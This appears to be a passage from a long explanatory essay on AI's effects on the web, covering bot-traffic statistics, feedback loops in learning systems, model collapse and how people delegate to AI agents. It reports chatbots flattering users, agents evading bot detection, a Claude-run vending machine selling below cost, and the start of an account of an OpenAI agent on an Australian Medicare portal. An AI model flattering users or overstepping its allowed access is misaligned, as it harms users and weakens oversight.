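People still generate more traffic than bots when files of all types are counted. flyingpenguin's polemical post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that Prince ignored this broader count, which shows that about two-thirds of traffic is human. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data and puts the bot share of traffic at 35.49 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, apparently on the broader count. It also notes a jump in several unrelated countries on a single day in September, which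 looks more like a change in how Cloudflare classifies traffic than a change in behaviour.

Even for HTML alone, June 2026 may not have been a turning point. Belson, writing for Cloudflare itself, reports that at the start of 2025 non-AI bots made half of HTML requests, seven percentage points more than people did. People therefore made about 43 per cent and machines of all kinds about 57 per cent, almost exactly the figure that Prince announced seventeen months later. By December 2025 the human share had risen to 47 per cent. According to separate measurements by the French technology group Thales, machine traffic overtook human traffic in 2023.

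The figure doesn't measure the number of agents, either. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which includes search engines' crawlers and programs that copy prices. One agent can also make many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the research engineer Sandi Besen estimates that one question to a research agent sets off about 20 searches. Suppose 100 people open ten pages each, and 70 of them also ask an agent a question that makes it fetch 20 pages. Bots then make 1,400 of the 2,400 requests, or 58 per cent, although every request serves a person.

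A count of page requests also doesn't measure attention. Tom's Hardware points out that people spend much of their time online in apps, streaming video and endless feeds, which generate few page requests. Someone who watches a two-hour film may request one page, while a crawler can request thousands in that time.

The bot count may also leave out some agents. Osmonbekov notes that agents that work through a browser and imitate human behaviour often get past bot-detection filters. In Ma and Wong's *Bots outnumber humans online*, Avani Wildani, formerly head of AI research at Cloudflare, says that telling bots from people is "a constant struggle" across the industry.

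### Crawlers that collect and agents that fetch

Cloudflare (2026) separates crawlers that gather pages to train a model from agents that act in real time on a person's behalf. A developer whose training crawler copies a camera review may use the text months later, along with millions of other pages, to adjust a model's parameters. When Finn asks a chatbot about the camera and it fetches the same review while he waits, the reviewer gains or loses him as a reader.

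Training has produced far more requests than fetching for users. Belson reports that it produced 32 times as many at its peak in 2025, although fetching grew more than fifteenfold during the year. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52 per cent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, and mixed-purpose crawlers for over 36 per cent.

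Agents that operate a browser are a much smaller group. DataDome, which measures traffic on a separate network, counted nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1 per cent of an average month's total. That was nearly five times their August figure, but growth rates can mislead when the starting point is so low. The security company HUMAN reported growth of 7,851 per cent in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, but also that training crawlers still produced 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic.

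The balance between collecting pages for AI training and fetching them for users can be very different on a single site. According to server logs in Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026), OpenAI's training crawler requested about 790 pages a day from that publication, while the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users requested about 11,100. A publisher that wants to know how AI systems use its articles has to check its own logs.

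### Visits that no longer happen

A shopkeeper doesn't mind much whether Finn or his agent visits, as long as one of them buys the camera, but a reviewer who lives on advertising needs people to see her page. Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio is a partial measure of how often online services send readers to the pages they crawl. It divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visits that arrive through links from that company's services. If a crawler fetches 1,000 pages and the service sends back ten readers, the ratio is 100 to 1. Belson reports that in the second half of 2025 the ratio ranged from about 25,000 to 1 to 100,000 to 1 for Anthropic, and that from September it was below 200 to 1 for the answer engine Perplexity. Google's ratio varied between about 3 to 1 and 30 to 1 over the whole year.

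These ratios show how few readers some companies send to websites relative to how much they crawl, but they don't measure how many readers those sites have lost. If a company doubles its training crawl, its ratio doubles even if every reader still visits the same sites.

Counts of website visits are better evidence. A Reuters Institute report, cited by Rondina and colleagues, found that visits from Google's unpaid search results to 2,500 websites fell by about 30 per cent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. It also cites several studies in which more searches ended without a click on any website when Google displayed an AI summary. Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow have also lost visits since chatbots became popular, and Wikipedia attributes its decline to chatbots. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by up to 40 per cent in less than a year,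 but this was the largest fall among heavily crawled categories, and Cloudflare sells publishers tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

AI summaries are a plausible cause of a good part of the 30 per cent fall over a year, because a reader who already has the answer has less reason to open the page. But Google may also have changed its rankings, and readers may have moved to video or social media. To isolate the effect of summaries, researchers would have to show them to some people and not to others who made the same searches, then compare how often each group clicked.

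If the reviewer gives up testing cameras, Finn loses a way to check what an assistant tells him, and the assistant loses one of its sources. Small Wikipedia editions face a similar problem. Rondina and colleagues describe a possible "doom spiral" in which fewer visitors mean fewer new editors, poorer articles and then even fewer visitors.

Publishers can try to keep crawlers out by listing them in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Belson compares the file to a "keep out" sign because it doesn't physically stop anyone, and Search Engine Journal warns that ChatGPT may bypass it when fetching pages for users. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a publisher who blocks it risks losing its remaining search visits. Publishers can use a setting called Google-Extended to refuse to have their pages train Google's Gemini models. But Google has no separate crawler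 for training, so publishers can't tell from a visit what Google wants the page for.

Cloudflare is also an intermediary, because it can block crawlers before they reach a site. Under the defaults in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), sites that have joined since 15 September 2026 block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but allow search crawlers. Owners can change these settings. If a new camera-review site keeps the defaults, Finn can find its reviews through a search engine, but an agent that Cloudflare recognises can't read them before it buys his camera.

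## How learning systems and their users change each other

Finn's feed showed him the camera review because its model predicted that he would watch it. If he watches it, the platform records another view of a snorkelling video and trains the next version of the model on that record. The record is the same whether he watches because he is interested or because the video is at the top of his screen. The model's predictions therefore affect the behaviour that later versions are trained on.

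The same feedback loop occurs outside social media. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges her more interest. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. In the paper's terms, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Such predictions can also cause their own failure, as when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it.

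Economists knew of this problem long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. They proved that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast causes exactly the outcome it predicts, but they did not show how to find it.

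### When retraining settles

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on recent records, deploying it and repeating the process. Suppose Finn would watch 10 minutes of snorkelling videos a week without any encouragement. The platform displays a type of video more prominently the more of it the model predicts he will watch, and each predicted minute adds half a minute to what he actually watches:

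$$\text{minutes next week} = 10 + 0.5 \times \text{this week's prediction}$$

If the model predicts 10 minutes, Finn watches 15. After retraining, it predicts 15, and he watches 17.5. The gap between the prediction and 20 halves every week. If the prediction is 20, retraining doesn't change it, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A model that starts by predicting 40 minutes approaches 20 from above, predicting 30 and then 25.

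If each predicted minute adds 1.1 minutes of viewing, the predictions never settle. The equation's only solution is −100 minutes, which is impossible as a viewing time. The table gives the predictions for three strengths of feedback, all starting from 10 minutes.

| Week | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
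| 4 | 18.8 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| 11 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 185.3 |
| Settles at | 20 | 100 | never |

With a factor of 0.9, the predictions are still far from 100 after ten rounds of retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that, in general, retraining converges more slowly as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 1.1, the growth would eventually stop because Finn would run out of free time or get bored, but the final level would depend little on his original 10 minutes.

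Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to models with many parameters. They write $\theta$ for the parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people respond to a model with those parameters. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the smallest average error, or loss, on the data that the previous model produced. If $L(\theta \mid \theta_k)$ is the average loss of a model $\theta$ on the data that model $\theta_k$ produced, the next model $\theta_{k+1}$ is the one for which

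$$L(\theta_{k+1} \mid \theta_k) \le L(\theta \mid \theta_k) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum and $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss. After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was before. In Finn's case, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$, which his value of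 0.5 meets.

The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, shaped roughly like a bowl with one lowest point. The losses of large neural networks usually don't meet this requirement. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability guarantees to a wider range of problems, using algorithms that learn from data as it arrives.

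Developers can also make predictions settle when feedback is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) adds a penalty for large predictions, which divides each new prediction by $1+\delta$. With a factor of 1.1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the update becomes (10 + 1.1 × prediction) / 1.5, which settles at 25 minutes. But Finn watches 37.5 minutes when the model predicts 25, so the prediction stays 12.5 minutes too low.

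Hardt answers that a platform that ranks videos needs only their order. A second video type that Finn would watch for 6 minutes unprompted settles at 15 minutes, below the first type's 25, so his own preference decides the ranking even though the feed's influence is large. This holds if the feedback is equally strong for both types. With unequal feedback, which Hardt's equations also cover, the order can reverse. Without a penalty, documentaries that start from 10 minutes with a feedback factor of 0.5 settle at 20 minutes, while shark-attack compilations that start from 6 minutes with a factor of 0.9 settle at 60. A penalty of $\delta = 1$ would rank the documentaries first again, at about 6.7 minutes compared with 5.5, but the platform would need a reason to apply it.

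### An accurate prediction can still be a bad result

When the model predicts 20 minutes and Finn watches 20, the platform's records contain no error, even if Finn would have preferred 10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it.

While the predictions are still changing, the platform can use Hardt's method to estimate its own influence from three consecutive predictions. For predictions of 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, the feedback factor is the second change divided by the first, 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which can then be used to calculate the 10 unprompted minutes. The method fails if Finn's interest changes for another reason, such as a diving holiday booked in the second week. It also fails once the predictions have settled, because both changes are zero. The platform would then have to alter the feed deliberately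 to find out how much of the 20 minutes it had caused.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. A platform can learn what people are going to do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to clicks, shows the difference. Suppose 65 per cent of divers would click on a snorkelling video without the platform's influence, and each percentage point the platform predicts above 50 raises the real figure by a quarter of a point. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 70 per cent, which matches the real figure. But a prediction of 80 per cent raises the real figure to 72.5 and gives a lower average squared error, 0.205 instead of 0.21. This prediction is further from the real figure, but the divers behave more alike, so their individual clicks are easier to predict. A company that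 minimises this error therefore has a reason to push people further than retraining would.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning algorithm can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people's responses jump abruptly. He also proves that such predictions can be useless, because they can match the outcomes they cause but explain none of the differences between people, while other predictions would have led to outcomes that were much easier to tell apart. So good accuracy can't show that a system has served its users well. To show that, users would have to say what they wanted, or the platform would need a measure other than clicks. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises an earlier analysis by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, who warned that learning from clicks could reinforce people's weaknesses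 and widen the gap between their goals and their actions.

### Switching a feed on and off

Researchers can test how a feed affects its users by assigning feeds at random. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

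About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who didn't. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

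The other 3,759 participants had started on the algorithmic feed, and switching it off had no significant effect on their views. The accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and 11.7 per cent of the users who switched to it followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who didn't. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

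In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The algorithms may still have influenced those attitudes, because the X experiment suggests that switching off an algorithmic feed doesn't undo what it has already changed.

The effects measured on X were modest, and several had p-values just above 0.02, so any one of them could plausibly be due to chance. An index that combined all the questions on policy and current events gave stronger evidence (p = 0.004). People who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority and may respond differently from other users. The experiment also measured only how the feed influenced people, not how X's model changed in response to their new behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues cite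 another independent study, in which a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's feed. Moving these posts did affect how people felt about the opposing party, so a feed's effect on those feelings may depend on which posts the ranking moves.

### How people pick up a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested more of the loop in the laboratory. They showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

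The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad. They traced this to noise in the training data. When they gave the network correct answers but altered 3 per cent of them towards "sad", its bias was also 3 per cent. When they gave it random answers with the same slight bias, it classified every group as sad. The random answers gave the network nothing else to learn, so it made the fewest errors by always choosing the more common answer.

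Next, 50 new people judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The researchers counted the answers people gave before they saw the network's. In a session without the AI, participants showed almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. By the last of six blocks with the AI, they had learned the network's bias and answered "more sad" 61.4 per cent of the time.

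A chain of people only didn't have this effect. People who studied the first group's answers were no more biased than that group, and those who then worked with this second group's answers still chose "more sad" close to 50 per cent of the time. How the researchers labelled the source of the answers also mattered. The share of "more sad" answers rose to only 55.3 per cent when they described the network as another person, and reached 54.6 per cent when they described human answers as an AI's.

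The same process can make people better at a task. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. A biased algorithm shifted estimates by a comparable amount in the direction of its bias, but participants thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one.

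Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. Before seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32.4 per cent of trials, and afterwards in 38.2 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly.

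These experiments don't show how far a repeating loop would go, because the researchers never retrained the network on the last group's answers. The researchers also don't know how long the effect lasts. Judging blurred impressions of faces in half a second is harder than many everyday decisions, so people may have had more reason than usual to rely on the AI.

Users' approval could reinforce a chatbot's bias towards flattery. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that leading models commonly flatter their users. Flattering answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, but also made them trust and prefer the model more. If a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, those ratings will favour flattery even though it harms the users.

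### Models that learn from their own output

Language and image models also produce text and pictures that end up in later training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, which can happen when developers repeatedly train new models on such data. Rare items disappear first, and then the models' output becomes less varied and less accurate.

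Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If the model generates 1,000 words for its successor, the chance that the rare word is missing is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a successor trained only on this text can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the real distribution, and training may fail to find the model's best version even with enough data.

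Critics of the more alarming predictions reply that developers normally keep their original data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) contrasts work in which each generation's output replaces the old data with work in which the output is added to the old data, and reports that the two can behave very differently. Keeping the original data often limits the damage, but the mathematical guarantee depends on further conditions.

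Hardt calculates how much fresh human data would help, assuming unlimited samples and perfect training. If 10 per cent of each new training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the latest model, 90 per cent of the model's initial error remains after one round and about 35 per cent after ten. If developers keep all earlier data and add equal amounts of human and generated text each round, the error still shrinks towards zero, but much more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

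Real training is imperfect, which helps explain why *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found less reassuring results. Diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, drifted steadily away from the real distribution when only 10 per cent of their training data was fresh. The arithmetic of Finn's feed roughly shows why. If each round adds one unit of new error and keeps 90 per cent of the old, the total settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If half the data is fresh, the total settles at two units.

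The effects of training on synthetic data vary with the setting. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites observed degradation in image, code and language models. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites one case where a small share of synthetic data did significant harm, others where developers avoided collapse completely, and some where carefully used synthetic data helped. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the general concern as a decline that continues until a model is useless. But it counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model that meets this definition can still be a good product.

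The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether people keep writing. Falling visits to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow could matter, because each question that goes unanswered on a programming site leaves the next model with one less human answer to train on.

### Approving a system that keeps changing

Suppose an inspector approves Finn's feed in week one, when the model predicts 10 minutes, and returns in week eleven, when it predicts 20. The code is the same, but retraining has changed the parameters, so the inspector never approved the system now in use. If the platform keeps dated copies of the parameters, the inspector can at least compare the two versions.

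Tests before launch are also limited because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, data collected under one model don't generally show how another would perform once people respond to it. A trial with 1 per cent of users helps, but can miss effects that appear only when everyone has the system. For example, a navigation app may save time for 1 per cent of drivers by sending them down a side street, but it causes a traffic jam if it sends everyone that way.

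When a learning system gives biased results, there may be no faulty instruction to remove. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a network trained on 5,000 human answers called too many faces sad, but it was 96 per cent accurate when they trained it on correct answers instead. The bias came from the human answers collectively, rather than from the program or any single answer. To correct it, a developer would need to retrain the network on better answers. Collecting those from people who had already worked with the network could make the bias worse, because they had become more biased than the original group.

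Restoring an earlier version is quicker, but it resets only the model. Finn would still follow the accounts he found through the feed, and the platform would still hold the viewing records that the later version produced. If the platform retrained the old model on those records, much of the change could return.

A central update also changes every copy that receives it. A bad habit spreads slowly among a bank's 500 loan officers, and some will object, but if all the branches use one model, the same mistake can reach them overnight. If people ask a chatbot 10 million questions a day, an update that raises its rate of wrong answers from 1 to 2 per cent would add 100,000 wrong answers a day. A correction spreads just as fast, provided somebody notices the fault. Comparing copies won't reveal it, because they all make the same error, so the operator has to keep an older version running for some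 users or check the answers independently.

A feed that learns online may change after every click, but a language model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed until the developer's next release. A chatbot's behaviour can still change between releases if the operator rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to a different search engine, so an inspector needs a record of these settings as well as the version number. The wider feedback loop runs from one release to the next, through the conversations, ratings and published text that the developer uses for training. This slower cycle gives people weeks or months to test a new version before it replaces the old one.

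Users can still change when a system's weights are fixed. In the face experiment, the network stayed the same throughout the six blocks, while the share of "more sad" answers from the people working with it rose from 51 to 61 per cent. Testing only the network before and after would not have revealed this change.

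## How decisions pass from people to AI agents

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, and the user may find out only afterwards what it did. A video feed, by comparison, can influence what someone watches, but the viewer still presses play. How many decisions pass to an agent depends on how the user words the task and which actions need approval.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose Ana tells an agent to renew the van's insurance for less than the 1,200 euros the company paid last year. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model repeatedly. The model only generates text, and the program turns some of that text into actions.

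1. The program gives the model Ana's instruction and a description of its tools, such as a file search, a web browser and a payment card.
2. The model writes a plan, which is to find the old policy, collect quotes, compare them and buy one.
3. The model calls a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, for example a file search for "van insurance", and the program runs it.
4. The program adds the result, here the text of the old policy, to the model's input.
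5. The model either calls another tool, which takes the cycle back to step 3, or writes a final report and stops. The program can also end the run at a limit on steps, time or money.

Ana's errand might take 40 rounds of this cycle, and she wrote only the sentence that started it.

Step 3 is a good place for a control, because nothing happens outside the model until the program runs a command. The program could hold back every payment until Ana presses a button. Mistakes at step 4 are harder to catch. If the model misreads the old policy and records the van's yearly distance as 10,000 kilometres instead of 20,000, it may enter the wrong figure on every later form.

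### What the instruction leaves out

Ana mentioned only the price in her instruction. The cheapest quote, at 940 euros, excludes drivers under 30 and raises the excess (the part of each claim that the company pays itself) from 300 to 1,500 euros. If an agent buys this policy, it has done what Ana wrote, but Finn, who is 27, is no longer insured to drive the van. Ana never thought about drivers' ages, because in earlier years she used a broker who knew Finn.

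A longer instruction would help, but some questions come up only during the task, as when a form asks where a van is parked at night. The agent can then guess or ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, paused to return to the user. In 35 per cent of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moment. An agent also can't ask about a gap it doesn't detect.

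An AI agent can make bad choices even when its instructions cover the situation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude was told to stock things employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for the drinks people asked for, but it also gave steep discounts to employees who requested them and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A rule about discounts might have prevented some of the losses. But Claude had already been told to make a profit, so selling below cost was a failure to carry out the task, which more detailed instructions might not have prevented.

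Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The improvement did not carry over to customers at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

### From advice to action within limits

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a more capable model doesn't have to have more authority. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Three broader arrangements are enough to show what changes for Ana.

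| Arrangement | What the agent does | What Ana controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Compares policies and recommends one | The purchase and every other action |
| Approval of each action | Prepares each form and payment, then waits | A veto over each action |
| Action within stated limits | Buys any policy that meets her conditions | The conditions, and the power to stop the agent |

When the agent only gives advice, Ana must take any action herself. The agent still has some influence, because it may show her only three of 40 policies, but she can call the broker before she pays.

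Ana stays involved when she approves each action, but she sees the task one piece at a time. Sending an insurer the company's address, delivery schedule or customer names looks harmless when each request comes on its own. By the tenth approval, the insurer may know more about the business than Ana would have agreed to share if she had seen the whole list at the start. People who get hundreds of such requests may also stop reading them.

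Limits save Ana this work but need careful design. If she lets an agent buy office supplies for up to 100 euros at a time, it can make 30 purchases of 90 euros and spend 2,700 euros without breaking the rule, so she also needs a monthly limit. A limit written in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, but if she sets the limit on the payment card, the bank will decline a larger payment whatever the model generates.

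Claude Code offers several of these arrangements in one product. By default, it asks before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes another option, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, checks each action for signs of danger, such as deleting many files at once. Developers can also skip the checks entirely, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. With the classifier on, the developer no longer judges the risk of each action.

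### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task has a 99 per cent chance of going right, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If checks find and repair half the errors, the remaining error rate is 0.5 per cent per step, and the chance of success rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 61 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly, the agent could make only about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

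Real errors aren't independent, so an agent can do better or worse than the calculation suggests. An agent that makes 100 errors across 100 tasks of 100 steps each gets 99 per cent of its steps right. If the errors are independent, about 37 of the tasks will contain none, but if the agent makes ten errors in each of ten difficult tasks, the other 90 will contain none.

Agents do fail in clusters like this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ana could therefore rely on such an agent for some jobs if she knew which ones.

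An agent can also recover from a mistake. When code fails a test, the program adds the error message to the model's input, and the model can try again. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of the progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

But some errors lead to others, as the wrong distance on the insurance forms would, and different checks can miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each repair half of the errors would together repair three quarters, and the second would raise the chance of success from 61 to 78 per cent. The second check would add nothing if it used the same model and missed the same errors as the first.

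### What a 50 per cent time horizon measures

METR compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

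The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR later estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The latest addition to its tracker, in May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this result is evidence of a long horizon but not a precise measurement of it.

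An AI agent with a 50 per cent success rate can be useful when its work is quick to check. Suppose a task would take Ana five hours, and checking the agent's work takes her one. Half the time she finds that it failed and has to do the task herself, so she spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 5.5, and she would be faster doing the task without the agent. If a failed attempt sends a wrong payment, the harm may outweigh any time saved.

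Dependable delegation requires a much higher success rate, and the tasks that an agent can complete at that rate may be much shorter. METR's curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. Then $\beta$ is about 0.86, and the curve reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about a minute and a half. This is an illustration of the curve, not a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

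METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. On Ana's errand, a program could confirm that she has a policy for under 1,200 euros, but only someone who knows the company would notice that Finn isn't covered.

### How much authority people give

An Anthropic study published in February 2026 examines in detail how much people supervise agents in practice. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents.

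People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

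This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Across all users, only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, while 17 per cent were because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, these users interrupt to give context or corrections in about three turns in 100.

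The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These times can't be compared directly with METR's horizons, because a task that takes a person five hours may take an agent much less time.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. People were involved less often in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. They were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or looking for unknown security flaws.

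Claude itself made these classifications, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't see whether its customers reviewed an agent's work later, so supervision would have looked weaker than it was. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test a result before using it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells these agents. It argues in the same study that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

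Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab has since designed its own study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In over half, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. Anthropic could not veto the findings for being inconvenient, but the researchers saw only totals that Claude had compiled, never the conversations. The sample included ordinary chats, in which "delegating" may mean asking for legal advice, so the study doesn't show how often people let agents act alone. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that the agents organisations used tended to be simple and supervised by people.

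### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model on questions that required internet research. One task, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, was to investigate public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Researchers get aggregated figures from this portal, so looking up public statistics there was within the task.

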